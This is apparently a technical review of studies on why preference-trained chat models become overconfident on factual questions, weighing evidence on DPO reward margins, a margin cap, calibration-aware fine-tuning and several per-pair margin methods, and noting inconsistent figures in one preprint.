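A wider gap probably makes a model somewhat more confident, but it doesn't explain most of the overconfidence measured in chat models. The most direct evidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, a September 2026 preprint in which Huang and colleagues measured the token margin and trained models with a cap on the reward margin. The cap reduced confident errors by about a third during very long training, but by only 2.4% after one epoch.

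The tests used 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure people, places and works. Each model gave its most likely answer, and a program compared it with a list of accepted names. Two annotators then checked by hand 500 confident answers that the program had marked wrong, and confirmed that 493 were false.

### Confident errors at each stage of training

Across five pairs of models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, the base models made 38 to 104 confident errors, while the chat models derived from them made 560 to 2,061.

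Huang and colleagues attribute most of this increase to changes in the models' weights, but judging by their counts, the chat format also seems to play a large role. Mistral-7B's chat version made 1,630 confident errors with the chat format and 864 without it, while the base model made 63. The format therefore accounts for about half of the increase. The same calculation gives two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models' prompt included worked examples and the chat models' plain prompt didn't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format had a much smaller effect on ECE.

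Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to see which stage of training adds the errors. Tülu 3 is a series of Llama 3.1 8B models whose developers released the weights from every stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the token margin and entropy for the first token of the answer.

| Stage | Token margin | Entropy (nats) | Confident correct answers | Confident errors |
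|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 3.63 | 6.5% | 63 (0.3%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.47 | 2.82 | 13.3% | 258 (1.2%) |
| DPO | 1.78 | 2.15 | 21.3% | 621 (2.8%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.02 | 1.94 | 24.6% | 852 (3.8%) |

The token margin and the number of confident errors both rose at every stage. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers (those above the 0.95 threshold) that were wrong grew less sharply, from 4% in the base model to 8%, 12% and finally 13%.

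DPO added the most confident errors, 363, but supervised fine-tuning multiplied them by the largest factor, about four. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor this kind of reinforcement learning trains on preference pairs, so a model can become more confident in its errors without being trained to widen a preference gap. Each stage also used different data, so we can't tell from this series how much of the increase at the DPO stage came from the DPO loss. When Xie and colleagues trained one model on the same tasks with different methods, supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than DPO.

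### When longer answers distort the count

The effect seems far larger in a second series, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose fiftyfold to 655 after DPO. Answer length may explain much of this change, since wrong answers averaged 3 tokens in the base model, 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 41 after DPO.

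Length matters because the confidence measure is the geometric mean of all the token probabilities. Suppose a model answers with a three-token name and gives each token a probability of 0.97. Its confidence is 0.97, so a wrong name counts as a confident error. If the model puts the same name in a sentence with nine other tokens at 0.85 each, its confidence drops to 0.88 and the wrong name no longer counts as a confident error. The name is just as probable as before, but the other tokens lower the average because the sentence could have been phrased in other ways.

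Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can also hide doubt. If the first token of the name has a probability of only 60% and the other 39 tokens in the answer have 99% each, the mean is 98%. A wrong name would then count as a "confident error" despite the model's uncertainty about it.

Huang and colleagues recognise that sentence length lowered the supervised model's count of confident errors. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the model made 1,473 such errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341. They also cite the fall in first-token entropy from 3.15 to 1.98 and then 0.70. But this measure is also flawed when a model answers in sentences, because the first token may be "The" rather than part of a name. The Tülu 3 models are easier to compare because their average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens.

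### Capping the reward margin

To test whether limiting the gap prevents confident errors, Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to

loss = −log σ( min(reward margin, M) )

M = M₀ · exp(−k · H / ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and the constants M₀ and k are 3.8 and 1. The cap M is lower when the reference model is uncertain. For Mistral-7B, ln V is about 10.4, so M is 3.8 if the reference model is certain, 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9 nats (the starting model's average on the test questions), and 1.4 if every token is equally likely. The cap is therefore only slightly below 3.8 for most prompts.

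Once a pair reaches the cap, its loss is constant and it stops affecting training. The cap works like SLiC's threshold and, unlike IPO's target, doesn't shrink a gap that has grown past it. At β = 0.1, a cap of 3.5 still allows the likelihood gap to grow by 35 nats. At that margin, the weight DPO gives a pair's gradient has fallen to 6% of its starting value, so the cap should matter mainly in long runs.

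The main experiment trained a Mistral-7B chat model on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs. Each table cell gives the result without the cap, then with it.

| Epoch | Token margin | Confident errors | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 / 3.60 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 0.282 / 0.279 | 47.6% / 47.6% |
| 2 | 3.75 / 3.68 | 1,745 / 1,605 | 0.301 / 0.285 | 47.2% / 47.6% |
| 3 | 3.92 / 3.71 | 1,890 / 1,612 | 0.324 / 0.291 | 46.8% / 47.5% |
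| 5 | 4.12 / 3.74 | 2,045 / 1,610 | 0.354 / 0.298 | 45.8% / 47.5% |
| 8 | 4.38 / 3.78 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 0.391 / 0.332 | 43.8% / 47.6% |
| 10 | 4.51 / 3.77 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 0.410 / 0.363 | 42.9% / 47.6% |

The largest difference in confident errors was 35.3%, at epoch 8. Over ten epochs, ordinary DPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the capped version kept it at 62.7% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 51.6%.

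### Less confidence or better accuracy?

By epoch 10, the two models differed in ECE by as much as they differed in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, as Huang and colleagues found for chat models, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 83.9% both without the cap (42.9% + 41.0%) and with it (47.6% + 36.3%). The capped model was better calibrated because it got more answers right with the same average confidence. Earlier in training, the cap lowered average confidence, by about 4 points at epoch 5 and 2 points at epoch 8.

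The effect on confident errors is harder to attribute to accuracy alone. Without the cap, the share of wrong answers that passed the 0.95 confidence threshold rose from 14% at epoch 1 to 19% at epoch 8, then fell to 17%. With the cap, it stayed at 13 to 14%. So the cap seems to have kept some wrong answers below that threshold, which would help a user who filters strictly by confidence even if the model's average confidence were the same.

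The cap may also have helped separate right answers from wrong ones among those with a confidence of at least 0.95. Their AUROC was 0.612 before DPO, 0.564 after ordinary DPO and 0.714 after DPO with the cap. If the cap only prevented damage from DPO, the AUROC would be about 0.61, so the further gain needs another explanation.

If the token margin drove calibration, nearly stopping its growth should also have nearly stopped the growth in ECE. The cap prevented about 80% of the growth in the token margin between epochs 1 and 10, but only about a third of the growth in ECE. Between epochs 5 and 10, the capped model's token margin rose by 0.03 while its ECE rose by 0.065.

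Late in training, from epoch 8 to epoch 10, the uncapped model's token margin and ECE kept growing, but it made 272 fewer confident errors. Longer answers could explain this fall, since DPO often lengthens answers and longer wording can lower the confidence measure. The results by epoch don't include answer lengths, so this remains a guess.

#### The effect of overtraining

A model trained for ten passes over 3,000 pairs could easily memorise them. Factual accuracy also fell by almost five points, which suggests that ordinary DPO was damaging the model more generally. Such damage could increase confident errors even if the gap itself was not responsible.

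The cap reduces both the gap and overtraining. Each pair that reaches the cap drops out of training, much as if the developer had stopped early on that pair. A run with a lower learning rate, or one stopped at the same distance from the reference model, would show whether training less by other means has the same benefit. Huang and colleagues didn't report such a control.

Stopping after one epoch compares well with using the cap. In the table, uncapped DPO at epoch 1 and capped DPO at epoch 10 both had 47.6% accuracy. The capped model made 9% fewer confident errors, but its ECE was higher (0.363 versus 0.282).

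#### Figures that disagree

Part of this analysis depends on which of the preprint's figures are correct. In the ten-epoch results, uncapped DPO has a token margin of 3.61 and an ECE of 0.282 after one epoch. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues report a margin of 3.90 to 3.92 and an ECE of about 0.377 for what appears to be the same run, and they give 3.61 as the token margin before any DPO. The starting model's ECE was 0.357.

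In the second set of figures, the capped model's ECE hardly changed, from about 0.361 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten. If those figures are right, the objection that its calibration got worse while its token margin stayed still no longer applies. But the uncapped model's ECE would then have risen by only about 0.03 between epochs 1 and 10. Its accuracy fell by more than 4 points over the same period, which would explain the whole increase and mean that its average confidence fell slightly. The equal average confidence at epoch 10 doesn't depend on the disputed first-epoch figures.

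Other counts are also inconsistent. At epoch 3, one table lists 1,890 confident errors for uncapped DPO, while another puts them at 9.19% of all answers, or about 2,046. The cap reduces confident errors at that epoch by 14.7% in the first table and 21.9% in the second. The main description of the cap uses M₀ = 3.8 and k = 1, but the appendix gives M₀ = 3.0 and k = 2 as the default.

The accuracy figures in the comparison of base and chat models conflict. One table gives Mistral-7B's base version an accuracy of 52.3% and its chat version 41.6%, but a breakdown by dataset implies about 36% and 48%, which would make the chat version more accurate. Lower accuracy raises an overconfident model's ECE, so the conflict affects how much of the chat model's poor calibration can be attributed to its confidence rather than its accuracy.

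### Does a wider token margin predict more errors?

The shorter runs are easier to interpret because accuracy changed less. Huang and colleagues trained the same Mistral-7B chat model for one epoch with different objectives, values of β and preference data. The table orders the results by token margin, and its last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, as above. The data came from UltraFeedback except where the table lists Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues.

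| Training | Token margin | Confident errors | ECE | Accuracy | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 1,615 | 0.357 | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| DPO on HH, β = 0.1 | 3.67 | 1,718 | 0.362 | 47.5% | 83.7% |
| Capped DPO, β = 0.1 | 3.69 | 1,591 | 0.362 | 47.6% | 83.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 0.370 | 47.4% | 84.4% |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 3.80 | 1,687 | 0.390 | 45.4% | 84.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 0.377 | 47.2% | 84.9% |
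| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 0.389 | 46.8% | 85.7% |

The three DPO runs on UltraFeedback are the best evidence that overconfidence grows with the gap. Lowering β lets the likelihood gap grow further, and as β fell, the token margin, confident errors and ECE all rose. The effect was modest, since even the run with the smallest β raised estimated confidence by only about 2 points, and the starting model was already severely overconfident. β also controls how far the model drifts from the reference model, so the gap may not be the cause.

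Estimated confidence never falls by more than a rounding error as the token margin widens. This doesn't show that widening the gap on preference pairs made the model more confident about facts. Both quantities measure how strongly a model favours the words it chooses, so one would expect them to move together whatever the training method.

Confident errors don't follow the token margin in the same way. DPO with β = 0.2 widened the margin but produced slightly fewer confident errors than the starting model. Training on HH barely widened the token margin, yet it produced the largest number of confident errors of any run in the table. Its margins on the training pairs were also much smaller, peaking at 9.0 compared with 36.7 for UltraFeedback. The preference data affected confident errors in ways the size of the gap doesn't capture. Some differences in the table are also small, and two reported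 results for DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 differ by 11 errors.

SimPO had a narrower token margin than DPO at β = 0.1, but more confident errors and a higher ECE. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a reference model. SimPO's lower accuracy is a simpler explanation for its higher ECE, because its accuracy was 1.8 points below DPO's while its estimated confidence was only slightly lower. Huang and colleagues tested only one target margin, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger γ makes a model more overconfident.

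#### Results on other models

The Llama 3.1 8B result is better evidence for a cap than the ten-epoch run, because the effect appeared earlier and with little loss of accuracy. In training that started from Tülu 3's supervised model, a second epoch of DPO widened the token margin from 1.77 to 1.86 and raised confident errors from 102 to 132, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. With the cap, confident errors rose from 91 to 94. These counts are small and hard to reconcile with the 258 confident errors that the same starting model made in the series of checkpoints, so the two tests probably used different prompts or settings.

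The cap didn't help on Qwen3-8B, where the capped model made 3.4% more confident errors than the uncapped one. DPO left the token margin at about 2.2, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a negative control because a cap can't help where the margin doesn't grow. That reading of the cap's effect is reasonable, but the result also shows that DPO doesn't always widen the token margin. Their theory predicts runaway growth when the reference model is uncertain, yet the margin didn't grow on Qwen3-8B, which began with a first-token entropy of 1.65 nats, nearly twice that of the Mistral model.

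The exact height of the cap also made little difference. In a pilot with 2,000 questions and k = 1, raising the cap M₀ from 2 to 4 changed the token margin only from 3.32 to 3.36 and confident errors from 139 to 141. Uncapped DPO had a token margin of 3.58 and made 153 confident errors, while the starting model made 140. If the permitted gap directly controlled overconfidence, we would expect the two caps to differ more.

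The tests of β support the same conclusion. A given cap on the reward margin allows a likelihood gap four times as wide at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.2. Yet the capped models had token margins of 3.69 at both values and made 1,599 and 1,593 confident errors.

### From the reward margin to the token margin

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why DPO should make models overconfident. They consider a preference pair about a fact the reference model doesn't know, so the model gives both answers similarly low probabilities. Because DPO's gradient never reaches zero, training keeps widening the reward margin. They conclude that the token margin must also grow without limit and the entropy of the first token must fall to zero.

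The first step holds only for a pair whose labels all agree. Xu and colleagues showed that random labelling errors are enough to give DPO a finite margin. With 2.2% of the labels wrong, the reward margin settles at 3.8, the same as the highest cap in the ten-epoch experiment. But this limit assumes the model can't learn which labels are wrong. After ten passes through 3,000 pairs, it may have memorised the wrong labels too, and the margin on those pairs could keep growing.

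The second step doesn't follow even with perfect labels. Suppose the reference model gives four possible first tokens probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the preference pair consists of the last two. Training could reduce the rejected token's probability to almost zero and share the difference among the others in proportion, giving them 56%, 33% and 11%. The reward margin can grow without limit this way, but the token margin stays at 0.51 because neither of the two leading tokens belongs to the pair.

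The proof misses this case because it equates the gap between the two answers in a pair with the gap between the model's two most likely tokens. The squeezing effect could connect the two gaps, since pushing down an unlikely rejected answer can move probability to the output that is already most likely. If that is the mechanism, overconfidence depends on how strongly training pushes down the rejected answer, and the same reward margin could produce different amounts of it.

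The theorem also concerns pairs in the training data, while the experiment tested the model on other facts. Huang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the training pairs and the test questions, so any effect on those questions must come from generalisation, which the proof doesn't cover.

ECE doesn't always rise when the token margin grows and the model's knowledge stays the same, and the appendix doesn't prove the further claim that it must. If a model is 40% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, making it more confident will at first lower its ECE.

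A ceiling of 3.8 on the token margin would not necessarily prevent confident errors either, because it would still allow the leading token a probability of up to 0.978, above the 0.95 threshold. The capped Mistral model's token margin stayed just below 3.8, but this match with M₀ appears to be a coincidence, since the cap applies to the reward margin and the capped Llama model's token margin stayed at 1.75.

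#### Evidence from inside the model

Huang and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, to see when it settles on an answer. In Mistral-7B, the token margin stayed near zero through roughly the first 85% of the layers, then rose above 4. The pattern was the same for correct and incorrect answers, in both the base and chat versions. Huang and colleagues had selected only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, so a wide token margin in the final layer was expected. The experiment shows where in the network the margin widens, but not that DPO caused it to widen.

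Their test of the model's hidden states is more informative. They trained simple classifiers on these states to tell confident correct answers from confident errors. In a late layer, the AUROC was 0.809 for the comparison model, 0.804 after ten epochs of ordinary DPO and 0.823 with the cap. Even after the longest training, the hidden states therefore still contained most of the information about which answers were wrong, although the output probabilities reflected it poorly.

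### Evidence from other studies

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a reply to them. The closest outside evidence is *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which varied β in DPO and measured reasoning instead of calibration. Across 13 measurements of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, the preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with scores on a set of logic tests. Other models showed different patterns. On Mistral-7B, GSM8K accuracy was highest at β = 0.02, although the model did poorly on the logic tests. A wide margin can therefore accompany a loss of ability that a standard benchmark misses, which makes it harder to attribute a heavily trained model's overconfidence directly to the gap.

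## Can calibration be kept or restored without losing helpfulness?

Developers can restore much of a model's calibration after preference training without an obvious loss of helpfulness, at least on multiple-choice questions. In the fullest test, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a short round of extra training cut the ECE of four chat models from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. It is less clear whether a preference objective can prevent the damage. Several newer methods adjust the gap for each preference pair and produce better answers, but their main results don't include calibration.

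### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours one answer more strongly than people do. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched them would write A four times as often as B, whereas a collapsed model might write A a hundred times as often.

DPO can cause collapse even when training goes as intended. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model gives both the same probability, a fully trained model is 4 times as likely to give A as B when β = 1, but about a million times as likely when β = 0.1. This needn't make the model less helpful, since most users would presumably rather always get the popular answer than get the unpopular one a fifth of the time.

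According to Xiao and colleagues, the harm comes when the same behavior carries over to questions with a right answer, and the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the options A to D, whether or not it is correct. This explanation fits the overconfidence they found, but they didn't test it directly. They didn't compare the models' preferences with those of raters or vary the degree of collapse. They show the ECE before DPO for only one model, in a plot, so it is unclear how much DPO itself contributed for the others.

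The choice of models also limits what the study shows about preference training. Xiao and colleagues chose four models from 2023 and 2024 for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Three had gone through DPO and started with an ECE of 0.156 to 0.201. The fourth, Vicuna-7B, started at 0.142. Xiao and colleagues say that Vicuna had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but when they describe the model they mention only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. If that description is complete, Vicuna became overconfident without preference training.

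### Retraining on questions with known answers

The remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains a finished chat model to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of the correct option. Xiao and colleagues trained with five passes through 3,000 questions from a medical exam dataset, a set of elementary science questions and MMLU. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters.

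The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter. Xie and colleagues improved calibration with the same kind of loss when they applied supervised fine-tuning to a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

The main baseline was temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If one of two options scores 4 points higher than the other, its probability is 98%. Dividing the scores by 2 cuts the gap to 2 points and the probability to 88%. The same option still scores highest, so accuracy doesn't change. The table gives results on 2,000 new questions from the same three datasets.

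| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

The improvement carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the researchers didn't use for training. ECE there fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069, and accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points.

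Temperature scaling did better than the table suggests. It removed 42 to 60% of the ECE with almost no compute, and on ARC-Challenge it slightly beat fine-tuning for Llama and Vicuna. On the original datasets, it also beat fine-tuning for all four models in class-wise ECE, a stricter measure that covers the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning made the models better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

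### Did helpfulness suffer?

Fine-tuning caused no consistent drop in win rates. The first column of results in the table shows the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model's. The other columns show win rates against a fixed baseline, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Against the original model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
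| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 51.7% | 21.4% → 22.6% | 44.6% → 45.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 46.5% | 2.6% → 2.6% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.5% | 24.2% → 22.9% | 19.4% → 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 26.0% → 26.8% | 18.9% → 18.3% |

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the Vicuna and Mistral results in the first column could reflect either a small loss or chance. Olmo's 62.5% is hard to reconcile with its slightly lower win rates against the fixed baselines. The researchers don't report answer lengths, so a change in length could also have affected the judge's choices.

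On UltraFeedback pairs, the share in which a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points. A model can therefore become much better calibrated on factual questions and still rank chat answers the same way. This measure counts only which answer is more probable, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two narrowed.

All the calibration tests used multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work. A model with well-calibrated probabilities for the letters A to D could still give a false name with high confidence when it answers in its own words.

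### Must high accuracy cost calibration?

Xiao and colleagues also propose a limit on how accurate a perfectly calibrated model can be. This limit, a*, is the highest accuracy among all versions of a network with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy below a* is in the "calibratable regime", where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above a*, in the "non-calibratable regime", the ECE must be greater than zero, which follows directly from the definition of a*.

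They also show that, at each accuracy, some model has an ECE of at most 2 × |accuracy − a*|. If a* is 60%, this bound is 0.2 at an accuracy of 50% or 70%. A poorly trained model can exceed the bound.

Nobody knows the value of a* for a real network, and Xiao and colleagues describe finding it as an open problem. They infer that preference-trained models are usually below a*, because fine-tuning reduced the models' ECE without lowering accuracy.

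To study models above the threshold, the researchers trained on the questions as well as the answers and added a penalty for miscalibration. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the original datasets, and ECE ended at 0.047 to 0.099. On ARC-Challenge, however, these models were about as accurate as those trained only on the answers. The large gain may therefore reflect something specific to the original datasets, such as similar questions in the training and test sets.

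The results for different penalty weights don't show a smooth exchange of accuracy for calibration. The table gives those for the Llama model.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 |
| Penalty only | 24.8% | 0.0002 |

A weight of 1, which the paper recommends, lowered accuracy by 6 points and left ECE about the same. Olmo and Mistral also lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%.

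These results show that one penalty works badly, but they don't establish a general limit. If a model has 83.4% accuracy, assigning a confidence of 0.834 to every answer would bring the ECE to zero without changing any answers, although the confidence would be useless for finding errors. The threshold therefore depends on what a given network and training method can achieve.

### DPO on answers with corrected confidence

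DPO can also teach calibration if the preference pairs are about confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty*, a paper from April 2026, tested this on long factual answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote each answer as a list of claims and gave every claim a confidence from 0 to 1.

An automatic checker compared the claims with retrieved evidence. A larger model then corrected the confidence and the reasoning behind it where they didn't fit the evidence, but left the claims unchanged. The target confidence was above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and close to 0 for unsupported ones. Each preference pair had the corrected answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

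These pairs isolate confidence better than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to the same prompt, and their rewards differ mostly because the answers make different claims and only partly because they express different levels of confidence.

A wide gap is also less dangerous on such pairs. Suppose the preferred answer gives a false claim a confidence of 0.1 and the rejected answer gives it 0.9. Even if DPO widens the gap until the model always writes "0.1", the stated confidence is still low.

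DPO was the third of four training stages, after imitation training and a first round of reinforcement learning. AUROC rose during the DPO stage on all three main tests, from 0.605 to 0.648 on FactBench, from 0.598 to 0.656 on LongFact and from 0.618 to 0.688 on a set of biographies. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.195 on the biographies but hardly changed on FactBench (0.157 to 0.159).

On the biographies, DPO was partly repairing damage from the earlier stages. The original model had an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.691, both slightly better than the final model's 0.189 and 0.676. But the final model's claims were much more accurate (65.9% versus 45.7%). On FactBench, the final model beat the original on both calibration measures.

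The experiment supports the view that the data matter as well as the loss, because ordinary DPO improved the ranking of errors here but weakened it when Xie and colleagues trained on other pairs. The evidence would be stronger if one study had trained the same model on both kinds of pair. The paper measures stated confidence, so it doesn't show how the answers' probabilities changed. It reports factual accuracy and recall, but no win rate for general helpfulness.

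### Fitting the gap to the pair

A single target margin treats obvious and doubtful preferences alike. Three newer methods vary the target or the strength of training by pair or prompt. They are designed to improve answers, and their main results don't include the calibration of those answers. The entropy-dependent cap that Huang and colleagues tested also varies by prompt, but it is designed to limit overconfidence.

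#### γ-PO

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, treat a narrow reward margin as a sign that a pair is ambiguous or mislabelled. Their method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target γᵢ, which it chooses by minimising

average of −log σ(reward marginᵢ − γᵢ) + τ × penalty for unequal targets

Lowering a target reduces the first term, especially for pairs with a narrow margin. The penalty keeps the targets from getting far apart. As a result, targets end up above the usual γ for pairs with wide margins and below it for pairs with narrow ones.

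If the usual target margin γ is 1, a pair with a reward margin of 3 gets 12% of the maximum push, and a pair with a margin of 0 gets 73%. If γ-PO raises the first pair's target to 1.5 and lowers the second's to 0.5, the pushes become 18% and 62%. Training thus shifts towards pairs that the model already separates well. HyPO instead pushes harder on pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order, and its developers also report better answers.

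When Sun and colleagues added γ-PO to SimPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.1 points on Llama 3, 1.9 on Mistral, 1.1 on Gemma 2 and 5.7 on Qwen2.5. The standard error of a single win rate was about 1.4 points, so only the gain on Qwen2.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Gains on Arena-Hard ranged from 2.2 to 6.7 points.

They also reversed some of the training labels to test whether γ-PO reduces the effect of noise. With 20% of labels reversed, SimPO's average score on Mistral fell from 26.9 to 23.1, and the score with γ-PO fell from 29.0 to 24.7. The score with γ-PO was still higher but fell slightly more, so the test doesn't show that γ-PO makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

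The paper calls pairs with a wide margin "high-confidence". The term refers to how strongly the model separates two existing answers, not to whether its confidence in a new answer matches its accuracy.

#### AlphaDPO

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, keep SimPO's reward but set the target for each pair at

γ + α × M*

M* is the pair's DPO reward margin, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. With α = 0.1, a pair two standard deviations above the average gets a target 0.2 higher than γ. Like γ-PO, the method therefore requires a wider gap on pairs that the model already separates well. With α = 0, it is the same as SimPO.

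Training has to treat the target, M*, as fixed at each step. Otherwise, the model can lower its loss by shrinking M* instead of improving its answers. When Wu and colleagues stopped holding the target fixed for one version of Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate fell from 58.7% to 2.7%.

In four set-ups, AlphaDPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than SimPO's. Some of this gain may come from having another constant to tune. On one version of Llama 3, two variants that used the reference model to adjust the target in opposite directions both reached 56.3%, while SimPO reached 55.6%. But on Mistral, one of the two did worse than SimPO, so the direction may matter there.

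AlphaDPO seems to change reward margins while disturbing the rest of the model less than SimPO does. Changing α affected the margins but left the likelihood of preferred answers about the same, whereas raising γ in SimPO makes those answers less likely. Drift from the reference model also stayed level or fell slightly as α rose. These results are encouraging for calibration, but they don't measure it directly.

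#### UNM-DPO

Both of the previous methods rely on the model's own margins to decide which preferences are clear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use human judgements instead. They trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer. The main version of their method, UNM-DPO, which they published in September 2026, replaces the quantity inside σ in DPO's loss with

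(reward margin − τ × strength of preference) / q

So a stronger preference sets a higher target. The scale q varies by prompt between 0.5 and 2 and controls how sharply the loss changes when a pair misses its target. If the reward margin is 1 below the target, the gradient pushing it up has size 0.73 with q = 1 and 0.31 with q = 2. Another version divides only the reward margin by q, so a larger q also raises the reward margin needed to reach the target.

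To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues trained five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured the reward margins on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. Prompts on which the pilots fell short of the target tend to get a larger q. A larger q may reflect disagreement among raters, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also reflect errors by the pilots.

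The best results came from a version that also divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length in tokens. This removes the extra weight of long answers without explicitly penalizing length. A reward model compared this version's answers with those of a DPO model that had the same number of final training steps.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts | Length relative to DPO |
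|---|---|---|---|
| UNM-DPO | 59.38% | 55.81% | 2–3% longer |
| UNM-DPO, length-normalised | 68.00% | 65.31% | 2–4% shorter |
| The same with q fixed at 1 | 62.00% | 56.56% | Not reported |
| SimPO | 61.00% | 58.94% | 1–3% shorter |

The researchers had used the 400 prompts to select the winning version, so 65.31% (95% confidence interval 62.0% to 68.6%) is the fairer estimate. Comparison with the third row suggests that the learned scale accounts for more than half of the lead on the 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 21.62%, versus 16.39% for DPO and 15.30% for SimPO.

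The size of the advantage is uncertain because Khorasani and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't fully retune the competing methods. β-DPO, for example, won only 9% of comparisons with DPO and produced answers more than twice as long, which suggests its settings were unsuitable. The pilots also required five extra training runs. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the length-normalised version won 61.5% to 62.6% of comparisons, with answers about as long as DPO's.

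The "uncertainty" in the method's name is about which of two answers is preferred. A prompt can have a large q because raters disagree about style, even when the model knows all the relevant facts.

### Cal-DPO calibrates rewards, not answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use "calibrated" in another sense. They want the implicit reward to have the same scale as the true reward, and they state that this differs from matching confidence to correctness. Their method adds two squared terms to a version of DPO's loss:

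(change in preferred log-probability − 1/(2β))² + (change in rejected log-probability + 1/(2β))²

The targets are changes in log-probability relative to the reference model. They come from assigning a true reward of ½ to every preferred answer and −½ to every rejected one, then dividing by β. With β = 0.1, the preferred answer should gain 5 nats and the rejected answer should lose 5. These targets are the same whether the preferred answer is slightly better than the rejected one or far better.

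Cal-DPO sets a target for the change in each answer's log-probability, whereas IPO sets one only for the difference between the two changes. In the worked example from the first section, the preferred answer had lost 5 nats and the rejected answer had lost 30. Cal-DPO would raise the preferred answer by 10 nats and the rejected one by 25, while DPO would keep widening the gap between them. Cal-DPO is therefore closer to the fixes for likelihood displacement than to those for overconfidence.

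During training on UltraFeedback, the preferred answer's implicit reward fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO. The margin between preferred and rejected answers grew with both methods. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues report that Cal-DPO also outperformed DPO on reasoning benchmarks and consistently beat earlier methods in tests that included summarisation and dialogue.

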